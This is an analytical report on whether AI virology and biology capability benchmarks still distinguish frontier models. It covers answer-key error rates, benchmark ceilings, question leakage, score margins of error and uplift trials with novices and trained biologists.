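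### How many answers are wrong?

No audit of a virology test's answer key appears to be public, so the best evidence comes from other subjects. It suggests that answer keys written and reviewed by experts still contain many errors.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the revised version, released in June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The two figures may differ because some corrections were for less serious errors. In mathematics, a careful expert can often prove that an answer is wrong, which is seldom possible with advice on a failed experiment.

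SWE-bench Verified shows how faulty items can produce a plateau. The benchmark has 500 software problems and uses automated tests to decide whether a model has fixed each one. Three engineers checked every problem before release. The best score later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out why. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, most often tests that required details the problem never mentioned.

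That makes about 82 bad problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a correct solution failed all of them and the other problems were fine, the ceiling would be about 84%. The leading models, at 80.9%, would then be about 3 points below the ceiling, rather than the 19 points implied by a ceiling of 100%.

An error rate doesn't translate directly into a ceiling, however. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, is broken. The best models still pass 80.3% of the tasks, more than the roughly 70% that would be possible if every broken task were impossible to pass. This is partly because some faulty tests are too lenient and accept incomplete work, which engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks. A model may also guess a requirement that the question left out, or know it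 from training. Because lenient tests raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, an auditor has to count the two kinds separately.

The audit closest to virology is of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. After two rounds of checks on samples of 300 questions, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025) estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. On a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%. If all the disputed answers in that subset were wrong, its ceiling would be about 82%.

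Like the VCT, the HLE subset includes questions based on contributors' own experiments, and Phan and colleagues note that outside reviewers often struggle to verify such answers from the literature. HLE's original reviewers didn't have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes, whereas other virologists reviewed and edited every VCT question, so the VCT's answer key may well contain fewer errors. But the VCT has multiple-select questions, which HLE doesn't, and each extra statement in them is another chance for the key to be wrong. The 18% figure is a reason to audit virology tests, but it can't replace an audit.

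### Estimating a ceiling by re-review

An evaluator can estimate a test's ceiling by drawing a random sample of its questions and asking new experts to answer them without seeing the answer key. When their answers differ from the key, the question's writer should have a chance to reply before the experts decide which answer is correct. The share of sampled questions on which a correct answer would be marked wrong estimates how far the ceiling lies below 100%.

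Estimating the ceiling doesn't require a huge sample. If experts re-reviewed 100 of 322 questions and found that a perfect answer would be marked wrong on 12 of them, the estimated ceiling would be 88%, with a 95% interval of roughly 83% to 93%. That is precise enough to show that a model at 60% has room to improve, but not to show whether a model at 85% has reached the ceiling.

The rule for settling disagreements among reviewers can matter as much as the sample size. In the HLE audit, several reviewers assessed each question, and sometimes one knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. Phan and colleagues report that if a single dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, the disagreement rate on the biology, chemistry and health subset would rise from 18% to 25%. That would lower the estimated ceiling from 82% to 75%.

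Auditing only the questions that models fail takes less work than a full audit and finds many of the errors that hold scores down, as it did for SWE-bench Verified. But it leaves in place the errors that raise scores, including wrong keys that match the models' own wrong answers. If an evaluator corrects a key only when the leading model disagrees with it, every correction raises that model's score, and the revised test can overstate the model's ability.

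Using AI to choose what people review carries a similar risk. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, an automated filter selected 286 of 731 tasks for review. OpenAI's agent-assisted review confirmed faults in 200 of them, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while human engineers found faults in 249, or 34.1%. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so the true rate could be higher than either figure.

The most thorough re-review of HLE came from outside the original team. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered all 2,500 questions, combining expert checks with repeated attempts by several models. It verified 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143, and left the remaining 689 unresolved. Some defects affected only the worked solution or the notation, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

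The effect of the errors is clearer from the models' scores. Eight leading models gained 7 to 10 points on average on the revised set, and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had been faulty. If scores on the other questions did not change, the faulty ones made up roughly a quarter of the set. That is somewhat more than the original team's estimates, but close to its figure for biology, chemistry and health when one dissenter is enough to count a question as faulty.

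With 689 questions unsettled, the ceiling of the original test could fall anywhere in a wide range. An evaluator could count these questions all as sound, count them all as faulty, or leave them out, but should report the choice with the result. Zhai and colleagues kept them as a separate group and recorded what kind of expertise each question would need. Such a group could be large in a virology test, because authors and reviewers in that field often rely on unpublished experience.

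Statistics can help decide which questions to review first. Hofmann and colleagues found wrong labels on many questions with low discrimination, meaning that strong models answer them hardly better than weak ones. *Lost in Benchmarks* (2025) uses a version of IRT that gives each question's chance of a correct answer a lower limit, to account for guessing, and an upper limit, called feasibility, which can be below 100%. Even a very able model would often fail a question with low feasibility. Neither method works well on a question that every model gets wrong, because a wrong label and a very hard problem produce the same results. Only people who can solve the problem can tell which it is, and there may not be many of them for an expert virology test.

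### Leaked questions

A leaked question raises a model's score without raising its ability. If a model would normally get 60% of a test's questions right but has memorised the answers to a tenth of them, it scores 64%. An equally able model that hasn't seen them stays at 60%, and the gap looks like a difference in knowledge.

The SWE-bench Verified audit found direct evidence of such contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem text word for word. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them, a separate judge model checked for this in the strongest cases. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much of their scores came from memory.

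One result suggests that memorization had a large effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible because their hidden tests required details missing from the description. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that wasn't in the description and placed it in roughly the right software release. Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. Memorization can therefore lift a model's score above the highest it could reach by working from the description alone, so a rising score doesn't prove that a test can still measure improvements in ability.

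Even private questions can leak, since evaluators have to give them to the models they test. A second private set lets evaluators check for this by comparing scores. HLE holds back questions to allow a similar comparison, because a model that does much better on the public set than on equally hard hidden questions has probably learned the public set itself.

On a test of dangerous knowledge, a leak can lift a harmless model over the pass mark and lead its developer to add safeguards it doesn't need, while a faulty answer key can keep a dangerous model below the mark. The two effects may partly cancel in the total score, which makes both harder to notice. Questions with known faults can help to uncover leaks. If a model repeatedly gives the key's wrong answers on questions where experts have since agreed on different ones, it may have seen the key, though it may also just share the question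 writers' mistakes.

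## Which virology tests still separate the strongest models?

The VCT still showed clear differences between strong models in July 2026, more than a year after Anthropic first described it as saturated. Anthropic's two long-form virology tasks no longer separate them, and the company has removed LAB-Bench from its list of biological risk tests.

The table gives published scores on the VCT and the long-form tasks. All but o3's come from Anthropic's system cards, which allow comparison over time because the company has kept running the same tests. A dash means the source in the last column gives no figure.

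| Model | VCT | Long-form task 1 | Long-form task 2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 43.8% | – | – | SecureBio, spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 0.55 | 0.635 | Anthropic, May 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 0.83 | 0.720 | Anthropic, May 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.9% | – | – | Anthropic, November 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.7% | 0.89 | 0.88 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.7% | 0.845 | 0.912 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
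| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | 0.79 | 0.90 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | 0.81 | 0.94 | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | – | – | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.0% | 0.77 | 0.89 | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | – | – | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | – | – | Anthropic, July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 0.802 | 0.872 | Anthropic, July 2026 |

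o3's score is the least comparable with the others. SecureBio averages at least ten runs of a model, while Anthropic usually reports the best result from several snapshots. Within Anthropic's series, the conditions seem fairly stable. The company says it did not change how it ran these tests for Opus 4.8, and changed only what it needed to keep tools and infrastructure compatible for Opus 5. VCT-V2 is dated 24 July 2026, so the Claude scores almost certainly come from the original 322 questions.

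Anthropic's figures also account for most of the 55% to 61% range that Hindustan Times reported for the latest models. Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 5 scored 56%, 57.4% and 59%, respectively. The 61% probably comes from another developer's model or from different test conditions. It may be the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, since a pre-release version beat every other model that SecureBio had tested on the VCT.

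### Did the VCT stop informing, or only its mark?

Anthropic called the VCT saturated in May 2025 because even Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the virologists' average, which is also the pass mark. But the test could still distinguish the leading models, and o3's score of 43.8% left more than half of the scale unused.

Later scores show that models still had plenty of room to improve on the test. Anthropic's score rose by 16 points, or about 52 questions, from Opus 4.1 (released in August 2025) to Opus 5. That gain is roughly four times the standard error of the difference, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

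Anthropic's description makes more sense if it means only that the VCT could no longer rule out a capability. But the company could have chosen a higher threshold, and it has kept running the test. In June 2026 it corrected the card for Claude Mythos 5 to credit the Center for AI Safety for its part in the VCT.

Akhtar and colleagues compare the best and fifth-best scores to check whether the leading models are still distinguishable. In the table, these are Opus 5's 59% and Opus 4.6's 48.3%, a gap of 10.7 points. If five equally able models each answered a separate set of 322 questions, the gap between their best and worst scores would be at least this large only about one time in twenty. A gap this large would be even less likely if they all answered the same questions, as these models did.

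The VCT can't rank the top three models, Opus 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, because their scores are within 3 points of each other, or about ten questions. It distinguishes groups of models better than individual models with similar scores.

Opus 5 is probably not close to the VCT's ceiling either. If experts disputed as many of the VCT's answers as they did in the biology, chemistry and health part of Humanity's Last Exam, the ceiling would be between 75% and 82%, at least 16 points above Opus 5's score. The VCT therefore still has room for higher scores, although evaluators have learned almost nothing about new frontier models since early 2025 by comparing them with its 22.1% mark.

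Model performance can also appear to plateau when a chart hasn't been updated with new scores. TakeoverBench, which tracks dangerous-capability tests, at one point showed Opus 4.5's score of 48% with a note that four months had passed without an update.

### What a small change in score can hide

Anthropic's cards give no margins of error for the VCT scores. The intervals below treat each score as an independent result on 322 questions. They are probably too wide because the models answered the same questions.

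| Comparison on the VCT | Change | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | +0.6 points | −7 to +8 |
| Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | −3 points | −11 to +5 |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | +12 points | +4 to +20 |
| Mythos 5 to Opus 5 | +3 points | −5 to +11 |

The VCT gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is about two questions. The newer model may still know more virology, because the interval easily includes a real improvement of 6 points. Opus 4.6 also scored nearly 8 points higher on the creative biology set. That difference also has a wide margin of error, but it shows why a flat VCT score is poor evidence that a model hasn't improved at biology in general.

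Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower on VCT than Opus 4.7, although Anthropic found it better on nearly all of its capability tests. The drop could be chance, or a real trade-off from training that improved other skills. It could also come from rounding, because Anthropic gives Opus 4.7's score as "0.5" in a sentence where it gives Mythos Preview's as 0.574. If Anthropic rounded to one decimal place, Opus 4.7's true score could be anything from 0.45 to 0.55, and Opus 4.8 may not have done worse.

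The rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is large enough to survive these doubts. It can't show which skill improved, though.

Opus 5 looks slightly stronger than Mythos 5 on the VCT, but Anthropic judged Mythos 5 the stronger model based on longer scientific work. The VCT result doesn't support that judgement but is consistent with it, because the interval for the difference between their scores includes a 5-point lead for Mythos 5.

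### The long-form tasks have stopped tracking progress

In May 2025, the long-form tasks separated Anthropic's models well. Opus 4 beat Sonnet 4 by 28 points on the first task and by 8.5 points on the second. Since then, scores on the first task have moved between 0.77 and 0.89 with no upward trend. Opus 5 scored 0.802, below the 0.83 that Opus 4 reached 14 months earlier.

Part scores that Anthropic published in May 2026 help explain this. They also suggest how the company gets fractional scores on a task that requires every subtask to be right.

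| Task and model | Design part | Protocol part | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, Opus 4.8 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Task 1, Mythos Preview | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Task 2, Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Task 2, Mythos Preview | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

In every row, the score for the whole task is the product of the two part scores. Anthropic doesn't state this rule. The rows for the second task also fit other rules, such as taking the lower of the two part scores, but the rows for the first task fit multiplication to two decimal places.

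If Anthropic does multiply the two part scores, a model needs about 0.89 on each part to reach the 0.80 mark. Multiplication also enlarges small differences. On the first task, Mythos Preview led Opus 4.8 by 2 points on the design part and 3 on the protocol part, but by 4 overall, which put Mythos Preview above the mark and Opus 4.8 below it. Random errors grow too. When both part scores are near 0.9, a typical random error of 3 points in each produces an error of about 4 points in the result.

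On the second task, both models earned full marks for design, the part that drove the gains up to Opus 4. Only the protocol part can still separate the models.

Anthropic publishes neither a margin of error nor the number of items for these tasks, so the smallest meaningful difference between models can only be estimated roughly, from the spread of the scores. On the first task, the seven scored models from Opus 4 to Opus 5 average 0.82, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If all of that variation were chance, two models would have to differ by about 0.11 to be clearly distinguishable. Some of the variation is probably real, so 0.11 is a cautious threshold, but no two neighbouring models in the series differ by that much.

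The small differences between Sonnet 4.5's and Opus 4.5's scores don't show that either model was better at virology. Opus 4.5 scored lower than Sonnet 4.5 on the first task (0.845 against 0.89) and higher on the second (0.912 against 0.88), and chance could easily produce both differences. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that Opus 4.5 had exceeded both of Sonnet 4.5's scores, and repeated the claim in its summary. The next card, for Opus 4.6, gives the same figures, so a later correction to the scores doesn't explain the claim.

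Scores on the second task may not be comparable over time. Its label changed from "pass@5" to "max of 5", and if the scoring changed too, that could explain part of the apparent progress since Opus 4's 0.720.

The second task looks saturated by the usual definition, because its six most recent scores lie between 0.872 and 0.94, close to the maximum and to each other. The first task is harder to classify. If its markers wrongly reject 5% of correct work in each part, the ceiling for the whole task is about 0.90, and the best models have nearly reached it. If the marking is sound, the models share a weakness and the task has stagnated. Someone with access to the failed attempts could check whether the mistakes are in the answers or in the marking.

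The VCT and the first long-form task no longer rank models similarly. Of the six models with scores on both, Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest VCT score and the highest score on the task. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the VCT score rose by 12 points, while one long-form score rose by 3 and the other fell by 2, so a developer relying only on the long-form tasks would have missed most of the change.

### LAB-Bench and WMDP

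In June 2025, Ho and Berg's review for Epoch AI found that most public biology tests had saturated. Anthropic used four parts of LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice test, and later results show that three of them have saturated.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Opus 4.5 scored above the human baselines on ProtocolQA (90.7%), handling DNA sequences (85.2%) and planning cloning work (75.8%). The model was given ten worked examples for each of these tests. It scored 69.2% on interpreting figures, below the human baseline, with no worked examples but with a tool for cropping images. Anthropic mentioned no cropping tool when it tested Claude Opus 4, so any improvement on figures since then could come partly from the tool.

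A score of about 90% on ProtocolQA leaves little room to measure improvement. Opus 4.5's score is equivalent to 98 correct answers out of 108, the number of ProtocolQA questions that OpenAI adapted for its own test. A successor that corrected five of the ten remaining mistakes would score 95.4%, a gain of less than 1.5 standard errors. If the answer key were wrong on five of those ten questions, even a model that answered every question correctly would score only 95.4%.

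The multiple-choice format seems to explain most of ProtocolQA's lost headroom, since the OpenAI models tested on the open-ended version still scored below the experts' consensus in May 2026.

Anthropic dropped LAB-Bench from its biological risk tests in February 2026, when it removed the tests that had saturated with Opus 4.5. Anthropic didn't name the saturated tests, but LAB-Bench and Deloitte's 33 questions are the two that disappeared from its list of tests concerning people with basic training. It kept LAB-Bench's figure interpretation questions as a test of general ability and still included them in the system card for Opus 4.8.

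Anthropic kept using the VCT after its models had passed the threshold, but it dropped LAB-Bench even though Opus 4.5 had not passed that test's threshold, which required human-level results on all four parts.

WMDP is harder to assess because the developers discussed here have mostly not used its biology questions. Anthropic's published lists of biological risk tests for Claude 4, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 do not include them. Reflection AI used only the 408 chemistry questions when it tested Beam in 2026.

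On those chemistry questions, 13 open-weight models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, a range wide enough to separate strong models from weak ones. The top three were within 1.2 points and statistically indistinguishable. Reflection AI took as each model's answer the one of the four option letters to which it assigned the highest probability, without letting it reason first. This method may understate what reasoning models know. The chemistry scores are also a poor guide to performance on the biology questions. Beam scored 62.4% on chemistry, near the bottom, but had the highest score of all on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

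### Open-weight models on SecureBio's tests

Reflection AI ran all 13 models under the same conditions, so its scores are easier to compare with one another than scores taken from several companies' reports. Each model answered every question three times, without tools or worked examples, at its highest reasoning setting. Some models copied a dollar sign from the answer template, so Reflection AI removed it before marking to keep the marking program from missing clear answers. Small differences in method like this are one reason to be careful when comparing these scores with Anthropic's.

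On the 107 text-only questions of VCT-V2, GLM-5.2 led with 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T with 55.5%. Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied for third with 52%. The gap between first and fifth place was about 6 points, smaller than its standard error of almost 7 points. Asking each question three times reduces that error less than using three times as many questions would, because a model that lacks a piece of knowledge will usually lack it on every attempt.

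The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test separated the leading models even less. Beam scored 61%, GLM-5.2 scored 60.7%, and three others scored 60%. All 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%. If 13 equally able models each took a separate set of 100 questions of similar difficulty, the best and worst would differ by about 16 points on average, more than the 12.7 points Reflection AI observed. Some of the differences may still be real because the models all took the same questions, but the published totals aren't enough to tell which.

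Every model on the list beat the expert reference score of 31%, so that score is no longer a useful comparison. Open-weight models appear to have stagnated more than saturated the test, since 61% is probably well below its ceiling.

Refusals make it hard to tell whether the Human Pathogen and Molecular Biology tests still separate the strongest closed models. After SecureBio corrected for refusals, only Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 outscored the pre-release GPT-5.5 on these tests, and they had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. If a model refuses 90% of a 100-question test, its score is based on ten answers, and each counts for 10 percentage points. The tests could separate the strongest models only if evaluators used versions of the models that answer every question.

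A comparison between Beam and Kimi K3, another open-weight model, shows that the choice of test can decide which model looks stronger.

| SecureBio test | Questions | Beam | Kimi K3 | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT-V2, text only | 107 | 52% | 50.5% | 6.8 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 61% | 60% | 6.9 points |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 48.5% | 59.3% | 5.0 points |
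| World Class Bio | 96 | 37.9% | 47.9% | 7.1 points |

Only the Molecular Biology test, which has about twice as many questions as the others, gives fairly clear evidence of a difference, with a gap of just over two standard errors. The score gap on World Class Bio is almost as large, but the evidence is much weaker, and the standard error in the table is probably too small because the test's 96 questions belong to 46 shared scenarios. Kimi K3 may know more general biology without being better at virology, or it may also be better at virology but the virology tests are too small to detect the difference.

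In arguing that Beam is safe to release, Reflection AI rates its biological risk as "Limited", partly because its capabilities fall within the range of existing open-weight models. The scores are consistent with that, but the tests can't detect moderate differences. On 100 questions, two independent scores have to differ by nearly 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so a model could be meaningfully more capable than its rivals and still get a similar score.

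### What developers now rely on

Anthropic's use of "saturated" has shifted. In February 2026, it described its automated tests of more advanced biological capabilities as "largely saturated", meaning that the tests could no longer help rule those capabilities out, not just that models had passed a human score.

Anthropic kept running the older virology tests but stopped trying to improve them. In May 2026 it said it had prioritized better tests for CB-2, the level that concerns novel weapons, because new frontier models already receive the protections that the older tests once helped to justify. This is reasonable if the protections work, since a more precise score would not change them. As a result, though, the public record of progress in virology depends on tests that their main user does not plan to improve.

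Language models have quickly passed one of the baselines on the newer tests too. In a task from Dyno Therapeutics, they predict whether altered versions of the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble correctly. The baseline is the score of a specialised protein model used in a simple way. Every Claude model from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 beat that score by reasoning alone.

The score on this task is the chance that a model ranks a working shell above a failed one, so guessing scores 0.5. By reasoning alone, Mythos Preview scored 0.837 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.798. When both could use the protein model, the gap shrank from about 0.04 to just over 0.01. A tool that does part of the task can therefore hide a difference between two models, even when neither is close to a perfect score.

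Another Dyno task shows that a test can stop separating the strongest models on one measure but still separate them on another. Models predict how well RNA sequences will perform and then design new ones. Across all the sequences, the correlation between predictions and true results was 0.786 for Opus 4.8 and 0.768 for Mythos Preview. On the best 5% of sequences, it was 0.214 for Mythos Preview and slightly below zero for Opus 4.8. Anthropic added the second measure because it separated recent models better. That is a sensible reason to investigate a measure, but an evaluator who picks it after seeing the results should confirm the difference on new data.

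Tests that can separate models now also matter because Anthropic uses comparisons between models to decide how much testing a new one needs. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran expert red-teaming and trials with human participants alongside the automated tests. For Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, it ran only the automated tests, reasoning that neither model exceeded the capabilities of a stronger Claude model it had already assessed. If those tests were saturated, a new model would look no stronger than the old one even if it was.

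The evidence that Opus 4.8 is less capable than Mythos Preview comes from several tests, not just one saturated test. Opus 4.8 scored 10 points lower on the VCT, a clear difference. Anthropic also compared the two models on nine general life-science tests, and Opus 4.8 did better on one, tied on one and did worse on seven. If the models were equally able and the tests independent, Mythos Preview would win at least seven of the eight untied comparisons only about 3.5% of the time. The tests overlap in subject, so the evidence is weaker than that, but consistent results across several tests can show a difference that no single test could establish.

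The automated results could not support the same argument for Opus 5, because it matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on several of the tests. When Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 in September 2026, it said it held the judgement "with some uncertainty".

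## Does a high score mean that a novice can do more?

A VCT score measures how well a model answers questions on its own. A person using the model still has to ask a useful question, recognise a good answer and act on it. Uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet, have found large gains on short written questions but no clear gain in completing a laboratory project.

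### Written questions

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest trial of written work, with eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, answered the written questions. They alternated between having access to models and having only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without models. Another 47 people, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did the longer computing tasks, usually one each, either with models or without.

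On the VCT questions, the novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, which is above the virologists' average of 22.1%. The 22.6-point uplift is convincing. It is roughly 3.5 times its standard error if each condition produced about 60 answers.

The lead over the virologists is much less certain. The standard error of the novices' 27.7% is nearly 6 points, about the same as their lead. The novices also had at least three times as long for each question. The trial didn't test virologists with the same models, so it doesn't show how far a novice with a model is behind a specialist with one.

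Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate across all tasks, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups, so multiplying a percentage by 4.16 overstates the gain. The gain in adjusted accuracy was still large, from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times.

Models did not help on a virology task that took up to 13 hours. People without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models did not help because they gave both groups the key published paper, so participants had to interpret a source rather than find one. If they are right, much of the uplift on other tasks comes from finding information. The result is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left part of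 the task out of the instructions, but it is still a reason not to assume that uplift on short questions carries over to long projects.

### What is lost between the model and the user

The best model available to the novices, o3, scores 43.8% on the full VCT, 16 points more than they did. They would probably have scored higher if they had submitted its answers to every question unchanged.

Some of the loss may come from the choice of model. Participants could use several, and they sent a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models gave different answers, the novices had to decide which to trust. About half of the novices with models expressed uncertainty when comparing answers, and 83% tried to check the answers they got. Checking could lead a novice to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

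Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring makes sense when the model is usually better than the user, but it would be a mistake on tasks where the model is usually wrong. The VCT's scoring rule may also exaggerate the loss, since a novice who changes one statement in a model's correct selection gets no credit for the rest.

Models improved the novices' answers more than their ability to tell which answers were right. When participants using models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Confident mistakes matter more in a laboratory than on a written test because they can waste weeks of work.

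On Humanity's Last Exam, people with models scored 27.8%, against 21.1% for the best model alone. This part of the trial had only 18 questions, so the lead is about one question, and a few participants had found some of the questions online. The result is therefore weak evidence that people add something the models lack.

The gap between models and their users may also shrink as people get better at using models, so it isn't a dependable safety margin. Refusals didn't seem to hold the novices back much either. Nearly 90% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. This figure comes from participants' written comments, which language models sorted, so anyone who struggled but didn't mention it was counted as having had no difficulty.

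### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

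Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks, without instructions or help from staff. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that used harmless materials to simulate producing a virus. The assessors did not know which participants had used a model.

Only 4 of the 77 participants with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Models made no statistically significant difference to the core sequence or to any single task. Cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing) came closest to significance, with 68.8% succeeding with models and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was larger and statistically significant, at 79.7% with models and 62.5% without.

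Participants with models also tended to get further before they stopped. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of participants with models than without completed the step. These 21 results are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. Still, they suggest that models helped people start and make progress, even though they didn't help more people finish.

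Bad advice from the models was part of the problem. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". On the cloning task, participants with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Participants who used the models heavily were no more successful at cell culture than those who used them lightly. Participants with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

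### What nine completions can exclude

The trial had only nine completions, so it provides little evidence about small or moderate effects. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubled it. If two more people with models had finished, the model group would have had the higher completion rate.

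The trial does rule out the large effect its planners expected. They had assumed 18.8% of participants would finish without models and 40.4% with them. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% without models and 27% with them. The 95% interval for the group with models runs from about 2% to 13%, well below both predictions for that group.

The trial could easily have missed a smaller but still worrying effect. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from about 7% to 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only 36% of the time.

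Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that novices with language models are 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability of some benefit is about 85%. The interval for the core sequence has the same upper limit, but it is for completing three particular tasks. The combined result is suggestive, but the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

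The uplift for a whole project can also exceed the limit for a single task. If a language model made someone 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each of three independent stages, that person would be about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. Uplift did not seem to compound this way in the trial, where the same statistical model gives an estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence. But it could in a longer project, so 2.62 may not be the most that a language model could help.

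The other reason for caution is that the trial used older models. Participants began with systems like o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Anthropic's best VCT score has risen by 16 points since the trial ended in August 2025. Torres says that newer models also seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong genetic sequences, an error that held participants back. Active Site plans to run a follow-up trial later in 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

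### Written plans and a threshold beyond the scale

Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 tested planning instead of laboratory work. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed.

Anthropic measured uplift by dividing each group's average score by the control group's. It considered the risk acceptable if the ratio was 2.8 or less, and significantly higher if it was 5 or more. The table converts these ratios to scores.

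| Group or threshold | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 25% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |
| Lower threshold | 70% | 2.8 |
| Perfect score | 100% | 4 |
| Upper threshold | 125% | 5 |

Ho and Berg noticed that even a group of perfect plans would have a ratio of only 4, so the upper threshold can't be reached unless scores can exceed 100%.

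Anthropic also gives the upper threshold as a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but doesn't define the term. Ho and Berg suggest that it might be the gain divided by the model group's score. That would make it the same as the fivefold threshold, because going from 1 to 5 is a gain of 4, and 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. Raw uplift could also be the difference between the two groups' scores, in which case the model group would have needed 105%. The required score is above 100% under either definition, so the model group could not have reached the threshold.

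A ratio of 5 is possible only if the control group scores 20% or less. Anthropic may have chosen the ratio before it knew the control group's score, which would explain the mistake, but that is a guess. The problem didn't make Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 less cautious, because it considered 2.53 too close to the lower threshold to rule out the risk. But a developer that relied on the upper threshold would have judged every model safe.

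Anthropic was right not to treat a ratio of 2.53 as safely below 2.8. It reports the scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13% without explaining the margins. If the margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6.

The ratio is so uncertain partly because it depends heavily on the scores of a few people in the control group. If the control group had averaged 20%, the model group's 63% would have given a ratio of 3.15, well above the lower threshold, but at 30% the ratio would have been 2.1. Thresholds based on the model group's score alone would avoid this problem, although they would not show how much of that score was due to the model.

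The trial adds evidence that uplift extends beyond short questions to plans that take days to write. It doesn't show that the plans would work, since every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic describes written trials as much weaker proxies for real situations, which also involve tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence.

### Trials with trained biologists

By 2026 Anthropic was also testing whether models could help people with scientific training. In a trial for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new biological methods. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. However, the expert markers did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

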